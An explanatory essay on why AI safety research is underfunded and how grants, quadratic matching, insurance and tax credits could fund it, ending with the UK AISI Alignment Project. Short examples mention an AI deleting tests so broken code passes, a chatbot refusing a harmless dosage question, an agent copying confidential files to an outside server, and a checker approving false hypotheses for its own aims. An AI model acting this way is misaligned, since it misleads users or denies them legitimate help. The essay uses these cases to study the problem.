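# Public funding of AI safety research and the costs it can share among developers

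## The costs of making an AI system safe, and which of them can be shared

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do some of it themselves. Governments and philanthropists fund more of it at universities, non-profit institutes and companies. The argument for increasing this funding is that some of the work of making an AI system safe needs doing only once, and everyone can then use the result. If outsiders pay for that work, no company has to fall behind its rivals to get it done. Each developer still has to repeat other safety work for every model it builds.

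### Alignment and the alignment tax

Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to repair a program so that it passes its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, but a misaligned one might delete the tests and leave the program broken. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. People disagree about whose intentions should count, but the problem of cost arises whichever they choose.

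Contributors to the online forum LessWrong define the alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This cost can include staff time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The contributors expect the tax to fall between two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system is as good and as cheap as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys everything useful about the system, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none.

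A safety method that makes a model slightly worse or more expensive may go unused even if it works. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explains why in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Customers who mind the difference can switch to a competitor with a similar model, and switching is easy when they use the model over the internet. A company that holds back a model for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, money that the leading developers can earn back only by staying ahead of their competitors.

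Leike gives the example of OpenAI, which launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. Leike concedes that this is weak evidence because the products also differed in other ways.

Market pressure can also favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which a provider sells other businesses access to an AI model. Those businesses bear costs when the model makes mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. But the analysis covers lower-impact errors that paying customers notice and suffer from. A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, or against a disaster that no single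 purchase makes noticeably more likely. The alignment tax is therefore most likely to keep a safety method out of use when the people it would protect are not the buyers.

### Leike's three taxes

Leike divides the alignment tax into three: a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax.

A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task that results from aligning the model. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous for a small child, and the chatbot might refuse to answer because safety training has made it avoid anything that resembles a question about poisoning.

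Researchers measure this loss in more than one way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two test scores:

$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

Here $T$ is the tax, $S_{\text{before}}$ is the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is its score on the same tests afterwards. A positive $T$ means the model got worse. General tests could miss the parent's problem entirely, since they may not include any harmless questions that look harmful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a definition closer to that case, the usefulness that safety training removes from answers to harmless requests, where a helpful answer is both safe and expected. It also compares against an unaligned model, so a model's existing weakness, for example in a less common language, does not count as a cost of safety.

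The performance tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, and Leike reports that most of the company's customers preferred it to untuned models of similar size, which were hard to steer. Customer demand gives developers enough reason to do this kind of alignment without a subsidy. The comparison left out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of work on evaluation and safety, also finds no reason to assume that safety training always makes a model less useful, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

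A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning a model: researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who supply feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, a company pays people to read pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better one, then trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Computing power has an opportunity cost even for a company that already owns the chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer divides its chips among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research, so any chips used for safety research must be taken from one of the other two.

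A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. For example, a company may have a model that customers would pay for today but hold it back for weeks while staff collect ratings, retrain it and test it again. Many of these steps have to happen in sequence, and most need some debugging, so a bigger budget does not shorten the wait in proportion.

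Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier drawn a parallel distinction between competing on performance, on cost and on date. How much each tax matters depends on the kind of race. If the first system past some threshold takes everything, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives a hundred days late. If AI spreads gradually through the economy over decades, the same delay hardly matters, and small differences in price and quality decide which systems prevail.

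### Fixed and recurring costs

Whether public money can relieve developers of a cost depends on how often somebody has to pay it. Somebody pays a fixed cost once, however many developers or users benefit. The standard example is discovering a training method. Each developer pays a recurring cost again for every model, or for every use of a model. Each of Leike's taxes has both a fixed part, which research could cover once, and a recurring part.

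| | Paid once, for the benefit of all | Paid again by each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tax | Research that finds a method with a smaller loss | Lost usefulness, or extra computing to make up for it, at every use |
| Development tax | Discovering the method; writing code that anyone may reuse | Raters, computing power and engineers for each model |
| Time-to-deployment tax | Research that finds a quicker procedure | Weeks or months of training and testing for each model |

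The performance tax is entirely a recurring cost. If a safe model needs extra computation to match an unsafe one, the developer pays for that computation every time the model answers a question. Research can reduce this cost by finding methods that need less extra computation, but the developer must still pay whatever cost remains.

Much more of the development tax is a fixed cost. Once researchers had published RLHF, no other company had to invent it, but every company that uses it still has to pay raters and run the training. Software and staff that a company assembles once and reuses across models fall in between, because their cost is fixed for that company but every newcomer has to pay it again. This reuse also cuts the time-to-deployment tax. Leike's team became much quicker at aligning models once it had data and code from earlier ones, though each new model still brought some delay.

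Leike also suggests counting far more broadly, by treating the whole effort of the alignment research community as part of the development tax on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. If some solution to alignment keeps working however capable the models become, then everything spent on finding it is, in Leike's phrase, "a one-time development cost". Leike separates this from the cost of aligning present-day products, which do not need such a solution. The suggestion matters for public funding because it treats academic grants, company teams and charitable projects as parts of a single cost that has to be paid only once.

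A single alignment solution that works for every generation of AI may not exist. Leike expects the methods in use when he wrote to stop working at some point, particularly when models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and he considers the possibility that each generation will need its own round of alignment research. Each round would still be a fixed cost that competing developers could share, since they could all use the same research. But the funder would have to keep funding new rounds, and the results would have to arrive before the models that need them.

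Safety research can stay valuable for a long time even if it doesn't solve the problem. Gan models it as building a stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk, so work done early protects more of what follows. But the model has only one developer, so it doesn't show whether a rival could use the same knowledge, which the case for public funding depends on.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

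Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, described how alignment fits into the larger task of making AI go well in a talk he posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarises his view as having two main approaches to the tax: getting developers to bear it and reducing it. Developers could be persuaded to bear it individually, or groups of them could be helped to agree to bear it together.

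The statements that AI leaders made in September 2026 are an attempt at the first approach. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. In principle, any of their companies could have slowed down alone at any time, but their proposals relied on collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation, because a company that slows down by itself bears the time-to-deployment tax while its rivals do not. Laws that oblige every developer to meet a safety standard are also examples of this approach, as would be a subsidy for a developer's recurring safety costs.

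Reducing the extra cost of making an AI system safe is a technical job. Researchers can improve the kinds of AI that are easy to align until they compete with the kinds that are not, or they can make existing kinds easier to align. Public funding can support both types of research. A grant can help produce a safety method that costs less, but it does not make a company more willing to bear the cost that remains.

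*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a low-cost safety technique that adds synthetic text to the material on which a model first trains. It needs no new algorithm, and its effect on general ability appears to be marginal. The paper also states the rule of thumb that the case for public funding relies on: developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and barely reduces the model's capabilities.

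### The argument for public funding

The argument has four steps, and each depends on questions that only evidence can settle.

1. Safety research is a fixed cost. Once one group has found a safe training method, nobody needs to find it again. The question that tests this step is how much safety work is discovery and how much of it each developer must repeat. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a reason for caution. Primary research does have large upfront costs, which is part of the standard rationale for public research grants, but much AI safety research consists of marginal improvements to techniques that already exist.

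2. Every developer can use the results. Leike holds that researchers ought to share progress on alignment freely, because everyone gains when AI is better aligned. Two questions test whether the results do reach everyone: whether the people who receive grants publish their methods, code and data on terms open to all, and whether a developer has the staff, skills and equipment to put a published method to work.

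3. So if the public pays for the research, no developer loses ground by having done it. This helps only if developers would otherwise have left the research undone, which is plausible where rivals can benefit without paying. It also requires governments and philanthropists to fund such research on a useful scale, so the way their programmes choose and pay for projects tests this step as well.

4. So developers adopt safe methods more often. One test is how developers respond to outside money, since a company might cut its own safety budget by as much as others contribute. Another is the size of the recurring costs that grants leave behind. Step 3 removes the penalty for doing the research, but the penalty for using the method remains. A developer that gets a method for nothing must still apply it to every model, and if the method makes the product slower or less useful, customers can leave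 just as they would have if the company had invented it.

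## Why developers pay too little for research that others can use

Public funding of safety research helps only if developers would otherwise leave that research undone. Around 1960, two economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a general reason to expect companies to do less research than would be good for everyone. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that competitive markets would pay for too little invention.

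### Knowledge as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to keep from people who don't pay. Knowledge is also a public good. If a company learns a training method from a rival's paper, the rival still has the method, and once the paper is out it is hard to stop anyone from using it. So a company that pays for research bears the whole cost, while others who paid nothing get part of the benefit, which economists call a spillover. A company deciding whether to fund a project counts only the benefit it can keep, so it turns down some projects that would be well worth their cost to society. Nelson applied this argument to basic research.

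Arrow explained why companies have trouble selling what they discover. If a developer offers to sell a rival a safety technique, the rival can't judge its value until it knows what the technique is, and by then it has the technique for free. A rival that does pay can pass the technique on to others at almost no cost and undercut the seller. The developer could instead keep the technique for its own models, but using it in a product reveals some of it, and staff who know how it works take jobs with competitors.

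Patents only partly solve this. Arrow imagines that someone discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, later inventors who got the idea of testing related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those inventors find. No workable patent law could track all these uses. Research that is useful only for further research is therefore the least likely to earn back its cost. This applies to some alignment research, such as an account of how a model represents a lie internally, which is of little use to a customer until somebody builds a lie detector from it.

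A patent that did work would let its owner charge for a safety method, and some developers would then run their models without its protection. Discovering a method may be expensive, but letting one more company use it costs almost nothing. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that society therefore generally benefits most when the price of knowledge is close to zero, but that private researchers who charged nothing could never cover their costs. At any higher price, some of those who could have used the knowledge go without.

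Research is also risky, because nobody can predict what it will find. Insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed, so companies mostly have to bear the risk themselves. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not have to make a profit, would need to finance research. These funders find it hard to decide how much to spend, and the best guide Arrow could suggest was the return on past research. They also find it hard to keep researchers efficient under contracts that cover costs whatever the result, although the hope of winning the next contract helps.

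In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of the 1959 paper, including its claim that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research than companies because they are more used to making their findings fully public. But Nelson had come to reject the idea that basic researchers take no interest in practical uses. Much fundamental research, including in computer science, starts from a practical problem.

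Nelson had also become dissatisfied with "market failure" as an explanation of why universities do research, because it explains universities by the faults of markets and leaves out how universities themselves work. Similarly, evidence that AI developers spend too little on safety research does not show that a grant programme will spend money well.

### How large the spillovers are

Spillovers are hard to measure because one company's research helps other companies by giving them ideas but also hurts them by taking away their customers. If the harm were larger than the benefit, companies might do too much research, each spending heavily to win business from the rest.

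Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used data on US firms to separate the benefit that one firm's research brings to other firms from the harm it does them. They used patents to identify firms that relied on similar technology, and sales to identify firms that competed for the same customers. Two firms can be close in one way and distant in the other, so the researchers could estimate each effect separately. To test whether research caused the effects, they looked at changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much firms spend on research. The benefit to other firms was much larger than the harm, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid.

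Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and covered nearly three times as many firms. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returned 57.7 cents a year to the economy (the social return) and 13.6 cents to the firm that spent it (the private return). The ratio of social to private returns had grown from about three to about four. Some of the apparent spillover may not be real, because a boom in one technology can raise both the market value and the research budgets of all the firms that use it. When the researchers used tax changes to correct for this, the estimated effect of other firms' research on a firm's market value fell by two-thirds, though the effect on productivity persisted.

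The estimates for publicly funded research are higher still. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) reports returns of 140% to 210% on US government research outside defence, compared with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 55% for private research. Jones and Summers estimated the return on all US research together and found that the benefits are many times the cost, even on conservative assumptions. Fieldhouse and Mertens give that estimate as 67% a year, but warn that the three figures come from different methods and are not directly comparable. Public research might do better partly because governments pay for more fundamental work, which has larger spillovers than product development.

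Defence research is an exception. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect on productivity within 15 years, and suggest that secrecy and the focus on developing weapons may be part of the reason. Publicly funded safety research could have the same weakness if its results stayed secret.

Governments can also free-ride on each other by benefiting from research that others fund. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) examined 69 foreign economies in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* and calculated that the United States receives only about half of the productivity benefits of its public nondefence research. A government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would therefore spend too little on research, as a company does.

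All of these estimates concern research in general. They measure outcomes such as productivity, sales and patents, so they would not include the benefit of a disaster that safety research prevented. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so it relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. The estimates make it likely that AI safety research also has large spillovers, but a government cannot use them to work out how large.

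### Whether the argument fits AI safety research

Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI safety research has the features that lead companies to underinvest in it. It consists mostly of ideas and algorithms, which economists find spill over to other companies more than physical assets do. Exploratory research also has large fixed costs, which a company must pay before it sells anything. When more companies share a market, each sells less and has less revenue to cover those costs.

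This last point seems to conflict with Arrow, who argued that competition gives more incentive to invent than monopoly does. But Arrow assumed that the inventor collects a royalty from every company in the industry. A developer that publishes a safety method collects nothing from its rivals, so it has to recover the cost from its own sales.

The case for a subsidy is weaker for marginal improvements, such as companies' many refinements to training from human feedback. Trout cautions that such improvements make up much of AI safety research. A small improvement costs less than a breakthrough and can make the company's own product better within months. It may also suit that company's models and data better than anyone else's, so less of the benefit goes to others.

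The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much exploratory research AI safety still needs, which Trout considers unclear. Many experts doubt that refining current methods will be enough for more capable systems, and some want to build AI in new ways that would allow mathematical guarantees of safety. Several branches of the field are also very young. Trout's examples include AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of an AI system that might be untrustworthy, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Funding research in fields this new may still lead to major discoveries.

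Developers' incentive to fund research also depends on whom it protects. Trout expects them to invest heavily in stopping chatbots from making things up, because customers dislike it and a company that solved the problem would have a large advantage. Research on rare catastrophes brings no such reward, because many of the possible victims are not customers. Bengio and colleagues also note that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

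Even when customers care about safety, the company that trains an AI model may invest too little in it. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, this can happen because the company does not receive the full value that safety creates for the businesses that buy access and for their users. Those businesses, however, tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it helps them win customers from one another.

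As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout points to reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. Trout also mentions OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said safety research should have more or much more priority. This evidence is suggestive, but none of it measures spending. A company can rush its tests and still pay for a lot of research, and the survey only shows what experts want.

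### An illustration with five developers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a safety method costs $100 million to discover and that five developers could use it. Each would gain $40 million, perhaps because its models would make fewer expensive mistakes. Each would also pay $10 million in recurring costs to apply the method to its own models, leaving a net gain of $30 million.

Write $F$ for the cost of discovery, $b$ for each developer's gain, $c$ for its recurring cost and $n$ for the number of developers. A developer will pay for the discovery alone only if

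$$b - c > F$$

This fails, because $30 million is less than $100 million. The discovery is worth paying for jointly if

$$n(b - c) > F$$

This holds, because the five developers together would gain $150 million. After paying for the discovery they would still be $50 million better off.

If the five developers split the $100 million cost equally, each would pay $20 million for a gain of $30 million and end up $10 million ahead. If one refuses and the other four pay $25 million each, those four end up only $5 million ahead, while the one that refused keeps the full $30 million. Every developer would therefore prefer to be the one that refuses. But if two refuse, the other three would each have to pay more than $33 million for a gain of $30 million, so they would not fund the project. Five companies might still reach an agreement, and some developers have paid into shared research funds, but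 each has a reason to wait for the others.

A grant solves this problem. If a government or philanthropist pays the $100 million and the researchers publish the method, each developer pays $10 million to adopt it and gains $40 million from using it, so all five adopt it.

Risk strengthens the case for outside money. If the research had only a 50% chance of success, the developers' expected joint gain would fall to $75 million, so they would refuse to spend $100 million on it even if they cooperated perfectly. A government might still pay if the method would also protect enough people outside the industry.

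Now suppose that the recurring cost is $50 million instead of $10 million. Each developer would lose $10 million by using the method, so nobody adopts it, even though it is free. A larger research grant would not help. Suppose a grant $G$ pays for some or all of the discovery, and the developers have shared the rest equally. Each developer's profit is then

$$\text{with the method: } b - c - \frac{F - G}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } -\frac{F - G}{n}$$

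The developer adopts the method if the first amount is larger than the second. The last term is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves

$$b > c$$

This condition includes neither the grant nor the cost of discovery, because whoever paid for the discovery has already spent the money by the time a developer decides whether to use the method.

Society can lose a lot this way. Suppose that each developer's use of the method would also prevent $30 million of harm to other people. The total benefit per developer would be $70 million, more than the $50 million cost, but the developer would receive only $40 million of it and would still not use the method. The research grant makes up for the benefits that developers' research would give one another, but not for the benefits that a safer model brings to everyone else.

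A policy can change the decision only by changing what a developer gains or spends by using the method. A government could pay developers to use it or fine those that don't, and in this example a payment or fine above $10 million would be enough. It could also fund more research to make the method cheaper to use. If that brought the recurring cost below $40 million, all five developers would adopt the method without payments or fines.

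### Quadratic matching

With an ordinary grant, the funder pays the whole cost and chooses the project. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes letting developers' own contributions decide where public money goes. Developers would give money to the safety projects they want, and the government would add more according to a formula from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If developer $i$ gives $g_i$, the project receives

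$$T = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{g_i}\right)^2$$

If five developers each give $1 million, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favors projects that many developers support because those projects have benefits that no single developer would pay for. A project with only one supporter may benefit only that company, which can pay for it without help.

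The formula also counteracts free riding. If a developer gives slightly more, the project's total rises by

$$\frac{dT}{dg_i} = \frac{\sum_j \sqrt{g_j}}{\sqrt{g_i}}$$

for each extra dollar. When five developers have given $1 million each, this equals five, so one more dollar from any of them adds about $5 to the project. A developer that gets only 20 cents of benefit from each dollar of research therefore still breaks even on its gift.

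The same reasoning works when the developers benefit unequally. Let $v_i$ be the benefit that developer $i$ gets from the last dollar of research. It keeps giving until $v_i \times dT/dg_i = 1$, which means that $\sqrt{g_i} = v_i \sum_j \sqrt{g_j}$. Adding this up over all the developers gives

$$\sum_i v_i = 1$$

Research funding grows to the amount that is best for the developers as a group, where the last dollar brings them one dollar of combined benefit. This assumes that they do not collude and that they ignore where the matching money comes from.

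In the five-developer example, gifts of $4 million from each developer would be enough to reach the $100 million, with the government paying the other $80 million.

Trout proposes funding the matching through a compulsory government insurance programme. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous experts think the model could be. They would want to fund research that lowers their fees, and the fees could also make them more willing to use the results. In the version of the illustration where the method costs $50 million to apply, a developer would adopt it if doing so cut its fee by more than $10 million. Without the fees, quadratic matching would pay for the discovery, but developers would not use the method.

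The main weakness is that companies can cheat. A company that wants to give $5 million could raise $25 million instead of $5 million by pretending to be five companies giving $1 million each. Separate companies can also collude. Suppose five developers each have $5 million to spend on a project that is useful only to themselves. If each funds its own project, every project gets $5 million. If each developer instead gives $1 million to each of the five projects, they spend the same amount but every project gets $25 million, and the government pays $100 million for research with no shared benefit.

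Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against both kinds of cheating, and that researchers need to test it more. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a government could probably spot a fake one. Secret agreements would be harder to prevent, because five companies can coordinate more easily than thousands.

### A mutual insurer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout suggests that governments require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, which is an insurance company owned by its customers. The mutual could use some of the premiums to fund safety research, since better safety would mean fewer claims. In the five-developer illustration, each member would contribute $20 million and end up $10 million ahead. Because membership would be compulsory, no developer could benefit without paying.

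American car insurers already do something similar by funding a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout gives the example of headlights that don't blind oncoming drivers. A carmaker gains little from these because most of the benefit goes to people in other cars, but insurers save money whenever there are fewer crashes. Trout says such cooperation between insurers is unusual. American nuclear power companies did not create a mutual or an effective body to regulate themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

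An insurer can also encourage developers to use safety methods by charging lower premiums to those that do or refusing to cover those that don't. A big enough discount would persuade a developer to adopt a method that would otherwise lose it money.

But the mutual would probably neglect the most exploratory research. Trout does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. The case for outside funding is strongest for this research, and Trout says that public grants remain essential. An insurer also has little reason to prevent losses beyond the amount it has agreed to cover. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

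Insurance can make customers less careful too, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout thinks a specialised mutual could control this problem. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the article.

### Tax credits

A research tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. Trout's article lists tax incentives for AI safety among other market-based proposals, including one from the legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, but does not assess them. Companies do respond to tax incentives for research in general, so Bloom and colleagues could use changes in them to study the effects of research.

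The credit would have to be very large to solve the problem in the five-developer illustration. If the government refunds a share $t$ of the cost, a developer will fund the discovery alone only if

$$b - c > (1 - t)F$$

With a net gain of $30 million and a cost of $100 million, the credit has to cover more than 70% of the cost. The government would then pay most of the cost with no guarantee that other developers could use the result. If the company kept the method secret, only one developer would benefit instead of five. The government could avoid this by giving the credit only for published research.

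A government offering a tax credit would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Trout points out that safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement, so companies could claim the tax credit for work they would have done anyway. The credit is also worth little to a company that owes no tax, unless the government pays out the unused amount in cash. Trout described many frontier developers in 2025 as start-ups with enormous losses.

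A credit for research, like a grant, does not affect whether developers use the method afterwards. To do that, the credit would also have to cover the recurring costs. In the illustration with a recurring cost of $50 million, a credit of just over 20% of that cost would be enough for all five developers to adopt the method, but the government would have to pay it each time the cost recurred.

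## How government grant programmes work

With a grant, a government can choose which projects to fund and set conditions before it pays, whereas a tax credit lets companies decide what to research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took the grant approach with the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 to fund alignment research at universities, non-profit organisations and companies worldwide. AISI leads the programme, and other governments, philanthropists and companies contribute money and computing power.

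AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes the programme's two research questions, which are how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how to design systems that don't try. Suppose a company worries that an AI agent working on its software will copy confidential files to an outside server. A project on the first question might build a monitor that blocks the transfer, while a project on the second might look for a way to train the agent never to attempt it.

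### From call to award

Researchers had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send in an expression of interest. This was a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the results they expected to deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging it:

- Relevance: the project must fit the programme's aims and fill a gap in existing knowledge.
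- Feasibility: the researchers need clear objectives, a workable method and a plan that fits the time and budget.
- Innovation: the idea must go beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
- Actionability: the project must produce something tangible, and the applicants must explain how the findings will reach people who can use them.
- Capacity: the team must have the expertise to do the work, and the budget must be reasonable.

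A proposal had to pass all five tests. The innovation test matters most to the economic case for public funding, because it let AISI turn away the small improvements that Trout worried about and fund research that companies are less likely to do.

The actionability test could work against research that is useful only for further research, which Arrow expected companies to neglect. An applicant with such a project will struggle to name anyone who could apply the result soon. AISI tried to prevent this bias by telling applicants, in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), that it had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits, or between theory and experiment.

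AISI gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, an expert who spent three or four weeks helping the team turn its short application into a full proposal. Sponsors could suggest a narrower scope, point out weaknesses in the method or match the budget to the work. This help is especially useful to people from other fields, such as economists, who may know a great deal about incentives but very little about how companies train AI models.

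A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel because they might have argued for proposals they had helped write. The other funders in the coalition could also score applications by their own criteria, so a project that did not suit one funder might still suit another.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60. The two-stage process spared the other 700 or so teams from writing a full proposal. It also made the first stage very quick. If AISI replied to applicants a week after the deadline, as planned, its reviewers assessed more than 100 applications a day.

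The programme started with £15 million, and new partners had brought the total to £27 million by the time AISI announced the awards in February 2026. That is an average of about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At the same average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33, so a shortage of money would have limited the programme more than a shortage of projects that its reviewers considered worth funding. AISI did not say how many of the rejected proposals it would have funded with a larger budget.

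The programme is still tiny compared with the industry it is meant to influence. Its £27 million (about $35 million) is one dollar for every $200,000 of the $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on scaling AI. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because most of the industry's money buys chips and data centres, and funding a mathematician with a new idea about alignment costs much less.

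### Three of the funded projects

The 60 projects come from fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. AISI describes three of them in detail.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. This should help the model tell facts from opinions and make it less likely to pick up bad habits from human writing. Another part has two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker with aims of its own might approve a false hypothesis to further them.

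Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, Computer Weekly reported. In a field this small, a funder can hardly avoid advisers with links to applicants. AISI's procedure was to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review.

A second project applies economics to the control of AI. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues work on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules, such as those of an auction, so that people who follow their own interests still produce a good outcome. The team wants to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. It will also study what an AI system should remember. A company could build an AI negotiator that forgets a confidential offer, which a human negotiator can't do on demand, so there may be ways of shaping an AI system's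 behaviour that don't work with people.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying how to make the training of AI models more predictable. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a procedure that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Many settings of those numbers can perform well, and it is hard to predict which one the optimiser will reach. Two models with different settings might give the same answers in tests but behave differently afterwards. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca have developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution. The project will test how it performs at a meaningful scale and whether developers could use it to steer training towards aligned models.

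The Stanford team will also test whether a technical change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, the alignment tax could be negative, and developers would have a commercial reason to adopt the method. They would have that reason even if the method did nothing for safety, and public money would then have helped them build more capable models. A funder that looks for safety methods with a low or negative tax will often face this problem, because a method that improves a safe model may also improve an unsafe one.

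The funding for all three projects pays for discovery, a fixed cost. If Energy Conserving Descent works, each developer would still have to adapt it to its own models and pay for the training runs. Using the LawZero project's results would take more work, since a company that wanted the full benefit might have to build a different kind of system from the one it sells now.

### What the money can buy

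The programme covers all of a project's eligible costs, normally between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists salaries, materials, minor equipment, travel, and licences for software, data and cloud computing among the eligible costs. Teams can also apply for computing power from Amazon Web Services and other providers, which lets academics run experiments that their universities could not afford.

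Researchers also need offices, electricity and administrators. A host institution can claim a flat 20% of labour costs for these overheads without further paperwork, so a project that spends £200,000 on salaries can add £40,000. An institution with higher overheads can calculate its own figure, but AISI then has to review it.

The programme does not pay for:

- equipment for long-term use
- staff training
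- the cost of setting up a new organisation
- a reserve for unexpected expenses
- lobbying

Some of these exclusions are routine protections for taxpayers, but others affect who can take part. The grant can't cover the cost of registering a new organisation, so researchers who want to found an institute must find that money elsewhere. The lead applicant also needs an employment contract with the host organisation. Most PhD students therefore can't be lead applicants, although they can be paid from the grant to work on a project. AISI said it could match independent researchers with an organisation willing to manage their grant.

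The ban on using grants to train team members conflicts with one of the programme's aims. AISI invited applications from people who were only beginning to explore alignment, because it wanted ideas from new fields. But it based its cost rules on the assumption that a team already has all the skills it needs. A physicist who wants to move into alignment can get advice from a research sponsor but can't use the grant to pay for a course. AISI also warned that applicants without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win approval.

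### Payment and duration

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was AISI's parent department at the time of the awards, pays part of the funding. It published a standard agreement for the projects it funds, but other members of the coalition can use different terms.

Under the agreement, DSIT pays monthly in arrears. The institution does a month's work and covers the costs, then sends a claim by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it.

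Suppose a team has a £300,000 grant for six months and spends £50,000 a month from the start of January. It sends its January claim in the middle of February. If DSIT takes two weeks to approve the claim and the full 30 days to pay it, the money arrives at the end of March. By then the team has spent £150,000, half the grant, without receiving anything. A large university can easily wait for the money, but a small non-profit might run out of cash. AISI can make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

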